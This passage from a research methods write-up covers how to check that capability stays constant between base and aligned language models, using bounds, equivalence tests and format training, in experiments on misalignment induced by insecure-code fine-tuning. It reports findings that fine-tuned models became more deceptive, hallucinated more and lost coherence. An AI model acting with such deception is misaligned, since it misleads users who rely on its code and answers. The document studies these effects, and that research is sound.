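Accuracy on answered questions is too high if the missing questions are harder than the rest, and too low if they are easier. The error is small when few answers are missing or when the missing questions are about as hard as the rest.

In the invented three-point example from the start, the aligned model has a = 60% and m = 15.85%. If it would get 80% of the missing questions right, its true accuracy is 63.2%. If it would get 30% right, its true accuracy is 55.2%. The observed accuracy is 60% in both cases, and we can't tell from the responses which case is real.

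Both directions are plausible. Refusals might remove questions from a model's best subject, as in the earlier chemistry example. Unreadable answers probably cluster on harder questions. That would explain why Qwen3-8B scored lower after a solved example fixed its format than it had on its readable answers alone.

One test in the audit of cybersecurity benchmarks drops unreadable answers from the denominator. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions and both were right, so its official score was 100.0%. Counting all 1,000 questions, its score was 0.2%. With standardised prompts and a tolerant extractor, the same model scored 70.9%.

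The bias is a particular problem along an interpolation path because α affects which questions a model answers. *JudgeSense* makes this point about rewording a judge's prompt. If the wording affects whether the judge answers, analysing only the answered items selects them by an effect of the wording being tested. Likewise, accuracy on answered questions is measured on different sets of questions at α = 0 and α = 1, so a difference in scores could reflect the questions instead of the models.

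### Comparing models on the same questions

One remedy is to score every model only on questions that all of them answered. This removes the difference in question sets and requires no new runs, but it makes the test smaller. In the invented example, the three models give readable answers to 50%, 89% and 84% of the questions. If these sets are unrelated, only 37.5% of the questions remain, and a path with 11 models could lose many more.

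Comparing the models only on questions both answered readably can still favour one of them. Suppose the base and aligned models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, with 50 of them in common. The aligned model answers everything, but the base model gives readable answers to only 50 questions, all among the 60 it knows. The base model scores 100% on those 50 questions. The aligned model knows about 42 of them on average, so it scores around 83%. Alignment appears to have lowered the score by 17 points, even though both models know the same number of answers.

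This happens because the choice of questions depended partly on what the base model knew. The method is safer when answers are missing for reasons that have little to do with knowledge, as seems to be true of refusals on hazardous biology questions. It works poorly for a base model that stops following the answer format whenever it is unsure.

Base models usually refuse few benchmark questions, so the researcher can test the base model on the questions the aligned model refused, using a prompt format that suits it, to check whether they are easier or harder than the rest. If the base model gets 60% of the refused questions right and 60% of the others, the refused ones are probably typical, and the aligned model's accuracy on the questions it answered is a fair summary of its performance. If the base model gets 75% of the refused questions right and 60% of the others, the refused ones are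 probably easier, and the aligned model's accuracy on the rest is likely to be too low as an estimate for the whole benchmark.

Filling in the aligned model's missing answers with the base model's accuracy would be circular, because it assumes that capability on those questions did not change between the base and aligned models, which is what the experiment is supposed to find out. Alignment training could have damaged knowledge in the same subjects where it taught the model to refuse. The base model's accuracy can indicate how hard the refused questions are, but not what the aligned model still knows. Likelihood scoring of the aligned model on the refused questions gives more direct evidence, with the limits already described.

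The check also needs enough refusals to be useful. With 150 refused questions, the base model's accuracy on them has a standard error of about four percentage points. Gemma-2-9B refused three GPQA questions, which is too few to analyse.

### Bounds on the missing answers

A researcher can bound a model's accuracy without assuming anything about the missing answers. The lower bound, which is the ordinary benchmark score, counts every missing answer as wrong, and the upper bound counts every one as right. If the labels are correct, the model's accuracy on the full set of questions must lie between the two. *JudgeSense* reports worst-case bounds of this kind beside its main estimates and notes that they are wide where refusals are common.

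Kassianik and colleagues ran the three GPT-5.6 models again after OpenAI verified their account, so their results allow a rough check against real data. The table gives percentages of the 117 runs, except in the column for runs that weren't refused.

| Model | Solved | Refused | Solved, among runs not refused | Bounds | Solved in later runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4 | 90.6 | 100.0 | 9.4–100.0 | 87.2 |
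| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8 | 33.3 | 98.7 | 65.8–99.1 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5 | 8.5 | 86.9 | 79.5–88.0 | 72.6 |

The later scores of Sol and Terra fall within their bounds, though Sol's bounds were so wide that almost any score would have. Luna's later score is below its lower bound, which can't be an effect of missing answers. Bounds apply to one set of responses and don't allow for sampling error or changes between runs.

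Something else evidently changed, because all three models also lost between 12.5 and 14.2 points on the defensive test, where they had refused nothing the first time. Their later Cybench scores are 12.8 to 14.3 points below their earlier success rates on runs that weren't refused. A general drop in performance between the two dates explains that gap as well as selection bias does. Kassianik and colleagues also don't attribute the changes to account verification alone. This is much less of a problem for researchers with both sets of weights on their own computers, who can keep everything except α the same.

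Sorting the responses in the three-point example into the four outcomes gives the following percentages.

| α | Correct | Wrong | Unreadable | Refused | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 30.0–80.0 |
| 0.5 | 53.5 | 35.6 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 53.5–64.4 |
| 1 | 50.5 | 33.7 | 0.8 | 15.0 | 50.5–66.3 |

All three ranges overlap, so they don't show whether capability changed. It could be 60% throughout, as the accuracy on readable answers suggests. It could also rise from 30.0% at the base model to 66.3% at the aligned model, or fall from 80.0% to 50.5%. If two ranges didn't overlap, the researcher could conclude, after allowing for sampling error, that accuracy on these questions had changed.

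Nearly all of the uncertainty at α = 0 comes from formatting, and no method of counting can recover answers the model never clearly gave. The researcher has to fix the format first, with solved examples, a suitable prompt and a tolerant extractor, and then count what is still missing. Suppose this cuts the base model's unreadable share from 50% to 5% and its accuracy on readable answers stays at 60%. The bounds on its overall accuracy narrow from 30.0–80.0% to 57.0–62.0%. The change between the endpoints could then range from a fall of 11.5 points to a rise of 9.3, and most of this range comes from the aligned model's refusals.

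## Testing whether capability is constant along the path

Better prompts, tolerant extraction and bounds on missing answers all narrow the range of possible capability changes, but a researcher still needs a rule for deciding when that range is small enough to call capability constant. The researcher has to set this rule before seeing the results, because each benchmark has several prompts, scoring methods and ways to treat missing answers, and one of the resulting curves may well look flat by luck.

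### One procedure for every model

The corrections fit together in five steps:

1. Before running anything, choose the benchmarks, the largest tolerable difference in accuracy, and the one curve per benchmark that will decide the question.
2. Run every model, including both endpoints, in a plain-text format with solved examples and in a chat format. Keep the software, tokenizer, token limit and stopping rules the same throughout.
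3. In each format, use likelihood scoring and generative scoring wherever the benchmark allows both.
4. Sort the written responses into correct, wrong, unreadable and refused, and report all four shares at every α.
5. Test whether accuracy on the same questions differs by less than the tolerance.

With 11 values of α, two formats and two scoring methods, a multiple-choice benchmark takes 44 runs.

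The benchmarks should cover abilities that could affect the later experiment. For fine-tuning on insecure code, a coding test matters more than a history exam, because a model that understands code better may learn something different from the same examples. At least one benchmark should include a sensitive subject so that refusals can appear. IFEval is also worth running, but its scores should be plotted as a separate curve rather than averaged with the others.

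The tolerance should depend on the size of the effect the experiment is meant to detect. Suppose a researcher expects the misalignment gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies to grow by 20 points along the path, and thinks each point of capability difference could account for at most one point of that growth. With a tolerance of three points, capability could explain at most three of the 20. If the expected growth is only four points, the same tolerance is far too loose, because capability could explain three of the four. Choosing the tolerance after seeing the curves would make the test meaningless, since the researcher could always pick one wide enough to pass.

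### Why a non-significant difference doesn't show constancy

An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equally accurate and measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. A high p-value means the data are compatible with equality, but they may be just as compatible with a large difference.

Suppose the base model gets 120 of 200 questions right and the aligned model gets 128. The aligned model alone is right on 28 questions, and the base model alone on 20. The 4-point difference isn't significant (p is about 0.25), but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 10.8. Treating a non-significant result as proof of constant capability would also give researchers an incentive to use small tests, since they produce such results more often.

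Strozzi's results include a real case of this size. A written procedure in the prompt raised the fine-tuned 2B model's score by 10.0 points and the fine-tuned 4B model's by 6.5, on the same 200 tasks. The 3.5-point difference between these gains isn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from −4.0 to 10.5 points.

Noise can also make a larger effect look like no effect. In one pair of runs by Schreiber and Goldstein, the misalignment gap of 1.34 for the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wasn't significant, even though the smaller gap of 1.00 for the base version of Qwen3-30B was.

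### A worked equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption, so the null hypothesis is that the models differ by at least the tolerance. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss that large and one to rule out a gain that large. At the 5% level, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the tolerance.

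Here is an invented result for 2,000 questions and a tolerance of 3 points:

| | Aligned model right | Aligned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 1,050 | 150 |
| Base model wrong | 168 | 632 |

The base model scores 60.0% and the aligned model 60.9%. Only the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Let g be the number that only the aligned model gets right, h the number that only the base model gets right, and n the total. Then

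difference = (g − h)/n = (168 − 150)/2,000 = 0.9 points

standard error = √[g + h − (g − h)²/n] / n = √317.8 / 2,000 = 0.89 points

The 90% interval is 0.9 ± 1.645 × 0.89, or −0.6 to 2.4 points. It lies between −3 and 3, so the two models pass.

They pass only because the analysis pairs their answers to the same questions. If the researcher treated the two scores as independent samples, the standard error would be 1.55 points, the interval would run from −1.6 to 3.4, and they would fail. This is a good reason to save the result for every question and not just the total.

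A difference can also be statistically significant and still pass the equivalence test. On 12,000 questions with the same rate of disagreement, a 1-point difference would have p ≈ 0.006, but its 90% confidence interval would be 0.4 to 1.6 points. Capability changes in this case, but by an amount the researcher had already decided to tolerate.

Many popular benchmarks are too small for this test. If two models are equally accurate but disagree on 16% of questions, roughly the rate here, the test needs about 1,900 questions for a 90% chance of passing at a 3-point tolerance, and about 17,300 at a 1-point tolerance. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would extend 4.7 points to each side, and even two models with identical scores would fail at a 3-point tolerance.

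Missing answers can also change the result. Suppose the aligned model refused 20 of the 2,000 questions (1%) and the researcher scored them as wrong in the table. If the model would have got all 20 right, the difference would be 1.9 points and the interval would reach about 3.4. The researcher should therefore repeat the test twice, once counting the aligned model's missing answers as right and the base model's as wrong, and once the other way round, and claim equivalence only if both versions pass.

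Capability counts as constant along a path only if every pair of models passes the test, which means 55 tests for 11 models. Comparing each model only with the base model isn't enough, since one mix could score 2.5 points above it and another 2.5 below, leaving the two 5 points apart. The tests need no correction for multiple comparisons because all of them must pass, but that requirement also makes a truly constant path harder to confirm.

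Capability can pass this test and still change slightly along the path. If it rises by two points in step with α, it is as closely correlated with α as alignment is, and no statistical adjustment can separate them. The argument for alignment as the cause is then that two points of capability are too few to produce the effect on misalignment.

### Reading the curves together

If the test fails, the different curves can help to find out why.

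| Pattern as α rises | Likely cause | What else could produce it | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative scores rise, likelihood scores stay flat | Better format compliance | Better multi-step reasoning, which fixed options don't test | Does the unreadable share fall by enough to explain the rise? |
| Letter scores rise, full-text scores stay flat | More practice with lettered options | A real gain that full-text scoring is too insensitive to detect | Score the full text with the options shown but unlettered |
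| All measures move together | A real change in capability | Benchmark questions in the post-training data, or weights damaged in mixing | Use newly written questions and inspect some responses |
| Scores fall only on sensitive questions | Refusals | Real loss of knowledge in that subject, or an outside filter | Count refusals and use likelihood scoring on the same questions |
| Scores jump at one endpoint | A different template, tokenizer or evaluation setting | A behaviour that appears only above some threshold α | Run the endpoint and its neighbour with identical settings |

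The probability of each alternative in the third column depends on the benchmark. If generative scores rise on MMLU but likelihood scores don't, the cause is probably format, since most questions need little working. On MATH the same pattern is nearly uninformative, because likelihood scoring hardly tests the ability to work through a problem.

The best evidence of a real change in capability is that every measure moves, but the measures share some weaknesses. For example, letter scoring and generative scoring both depend on how well a model handles a list of options. Agreement between full-text scoring and written answers scored with a tolerant extractor is more convincing because these two methods have less in common.

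Several patterns can also occur on the same path and partly cancel each other out, so the researcher should look at the four outcome shares even when the main curve passes.

### Teaching every model the answer format

If prompts can't close the format gap, the researcher can remove it by giving every model the same brief training on the task before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this remedy on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They wanted to know why models trained after November 2023 scored higher than older ones pretrained with the same amount of compute. They suspected that developers had begun adding more material resembling benchmark tasks to the pretraining data.

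To equalise this preparation, they fine-tuned every model for three epochs (passes through the data) on the same examples. They used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 problems for mathematics. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between newer and older models trained with equal compute.

| Benchmark | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
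| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations), lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

A further experiment, using only older models, supports this explanation. One group received a single epoch of the task training and beat the untrained group by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the gap between newer and older models. After both groups received the full training, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test. So the method can remove an advantage known to come from task training.

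The ARC-Challenge gap also depended on the scoring method. It was 12.0 points with lettered options, but only 0.1 when the program scored the full text of each option. This is the second pattern in the table above and suggests that the newer models were better at the multiple-choice form without knowing more science. Training on the MMLU practice questions nearly closed the ARC and HellaSwag gaps as well, so the training data need to resemble the form of the test more than its content.

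The remedy worked less well on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, both in the Hu, Minixhofer and Collier sweep. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect a format mismatch, since most of their practice questions had four options and MMLU-Pro has ten. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the training reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6.

### Does the training teach format or ability?

Fine-tuning on six hundred thousand mathematics problems can substantially improve a model's mathematics. If alignment training had already improved the aligned model's mathematics, this fine-tuning might give the base model much of the same improvement and make the two look equal. A flat curve after fine-tuning would then show only that the models can reach the same level, and not that they were equal beforehand.

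Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, distinguish "model potential", which they measure, from out-of-the-box performance. They fine-tuned 61 base and aligned models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using up to 50,000 examples per benchmark. Fine-tuning made the model rankings more consistent across benchmarks, raising their rank correlation from 0.52 to 0.76.

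Their rankings include base models and their aligned versions, the two ends of a possible path. On one of two question-answering tests they use as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B and its aligned version ranked 1st and 17th before fine-tuning and 1st and 2nd after it. Qwen2.5-14B and its aligned version went from 2nd and 24th to 3rd and 4th. Other pairs stayed further apart, such as Qwen2.5-7B and its aligned version at 13th and 22nd. Ranks don't show how many points separate two models, but alignment probably didn't destroy much of the knowledge in the first two pairs, because a modest fine-tune closed most of the gap in rank.

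A smaller dataset leaves less room to teach new skills, but the choice of examples matters more. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 worked solutions from each of four public datasets. MATH500 scores differed by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and almost no labelled data. In the first stage, the model trains on one problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format. In the second, it answers the benchmark questions many times and receives a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. Using a different problem in the first stage changed the MATH500 score by less than one point. When the researchers trained the model on half the test and scored it on the other half, the results were nearly the same,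 so the gains don't come from memorising particular questions.

This method was applied to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a range of versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. Those versions originally led the base model by 27 points on average, but the lead almost disappeared after the extra training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's solutions, kept a consistent advantage, so the method can leave some real differences visible. The 27-point figure combines scores from different papers, though, so some of the original lead may come from differences in evaluation.

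Besides fixing the format, rewarding the most common answer can push a model that solves a problem in 60% of attempts toward solving it every time.

Strozzi met the same difficulty with only 353 training examples. A model may score higher because it writes the required answer line, because structuring its reply makes it reason more carefully, or because it has learned the procedure in the examples. Strozzi argues that these contributions aren't independent and declines to estimate how much each one adds.

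For a path, the safest fine-tune probably uses a few hundred very easy questions in the benchmark's format, with content that every model has already learned. The researcher can check whether the models learned anything beyond the format by comparing full-text likelihood scores before and after fine-tuning. If those scores stay the same while generative scores rise, the models probably learned mostly format.

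### Keeping format training out of the experiment

Format training can change the alignment of the models it is meant to help measure. Schreiber and Goldstein observed some loss of alignment even after training on secure code. They also cite Rim and colleagues (2025), who found that harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

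The researcher should therefore train and test a copy of each mix, then discard the copy and use the original in the insecure-code experiment. After that experiment, the researcher can train and test new copies to measure whether capability has changed. With 11 mixes and three random seeds, each round takes 33 short training runs per benchmark format, which is manageable for small models but requires a lot of compute for large ones.

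A drawback of this separation is that the copy's score shows what a mix can do after a little help, but the mix used in the experiment hasn't had that help and may still follow instructions badly.

### Is instruction following a capability?

Researchers treat instruction following differently when they measure capability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that the standard MMLU format mixes knowledge with skill at answering multiple-choice questions, and they try to remove the effect of that skill. Domingues and colleagues deliberately include instruction following in the capability score of EMERGE, their misalignment benchmark. IFEval makes up a third of that score because, they argue, the misalignment questions require a model to follow open-ended instructions.

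Both choices are reasonable, since one concerns what a model knows and the other how well it can respond to a request.

The experiment on induced misalignment is harder, because instruction following may affect what a model learns from the training data. In an insecure-code dataset, a user requests code and receives code with an undisclosed vulnerability. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on such data, misalignment rose most on deception, by 23.1 percentage points. They suggest the model may treat undisclosed insecure code as something close to deceiving the user.

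If that is right, the lesson depends on the model treating the example as a reply to someone who wanted help. An aligned model has trained on a lot of text of that kind, but a model near the base end may learn only that flawed code tends to follow such requests. This is speculative, but it would make instruction following part of the cause. Correcting for instruction following would then flatten the capability curve and hide a real difference between the models, and the researcher would attribute the whole effect to alignment.

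Instruction following can't stay constant along a base-to-aligned path, as the steep IFEval curves show. It may be better to start from a checkpoint that has had instruction tuning but no preference or safety training, as Lin and colleagues did when studying the alignment tax. Both endpoints can then follow instructions, and the IFEval curve shows whether the remaining difference is small enough. But the path would cover less of alignment training, so any effect might be smaller and harder to detect.

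The length of fine-tuning also matters. In both of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs with the aligned DeepSeek-V3.1, a significant misalignment gap appeared at the first checkpoint after step 8 of about 40. With the base version, a gap appeared in only one run, at the first checkpoint after step 36. An experiment that stopped at step 30 would have found misalignment only in the aligned version. Noise could explain part of the delay, since a noisier gap takes longer to become significant. It would still be sensible to save checkpoints for every mix and compare them once they have learned the coding task equally well.

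### Capability loss in misalignment scores

A change in capability alone can also change the induced-misalignment score. EMERGE tests eight behaviours with 3,202 prompts. For hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, judge models compare the reply with a reference answer or known fact. For the other four, including dangerous content and help with weapons, a refusal or a safe reply counts as aligned.

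Forgetting can raise the scores in the first group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives false answers to 30% of the hallucination prompts. If fine-tuning makes it forget a tenth of what it had answered correctly, the rate rises to 37%. EMERGE divides the change by the largest possible increase, which gives 7/70, or a shift of 0.10. That would be half the hallucination shift of 0.20 measured for Gemma-3-12B. In the second group, forgetting could lower the score, because a model that has forgotten chemistry can't give useful instructions for a weapon even if it stops refusing.

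EMERGE flags a model if its average score on ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and IFEval falls by more than five points while misalignment rises. Two of the eight models, Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B, met both conditions, and the others stayed within 1.7 points of their starting scores. Domingues and colleagues point out that Gemma-3-4B's misalignment shift was only moderate, so capability loss can't explain all the results. Gemma-3-12B had nearly the same misalignment shift as Gemma-3-4B (0.220 versus 0.217), even though its capability rose by 1.3 points while Gemma-3-4B's fell by 5.9.

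The flag is a useful warning, but its absence doesn't show that capability stayed constant, since a model that loses four points isn't flagged. A model can also be flagged when it has forgotten nothing, because a loss of more than 15 points on IFEval alone is enough. The tests are short and zero-shot, with 200 GSM8K questions and a limit of 320 tokens per solution, so mixes near the base end could also lose points because of formatting.

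Incoherent replies cause a selection problem like the one with refusals. EMERGE leaves them out of the misalignment rate. After fine-tuning, the share of coherent replies from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 percentage points, although its capability score rose slightly. The fine-tuned model's misalignment rate therefore covers a smaller and possibly unusual set of replies.

Misalignment can also lower capability scores. Several of the training datasets contain deliberately incorrect answers on subjects such as finance and science. A model that learns to answer incorrectly may do the same on ARC or GSM8K without having lost any knowledge, and adjusting for its lower score would then remove part of the effect under study. Including correctly solved examples in the prompt could help identify such cases, since a recovery in accuracy would show that the model still had the knowledge.

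Both misalignment studies fine-tuned released models rather than mixes, so they don't show how these problems change with α. An experiment on a path would have to check capability again after fine-tuning, with an equivalence test between the insecure-code and secure-code copies at each α. If the insecure-code copies lose more capability as α rises, the misalignment gap could widen for that reason alone, even if all the original mixes were equally capable.
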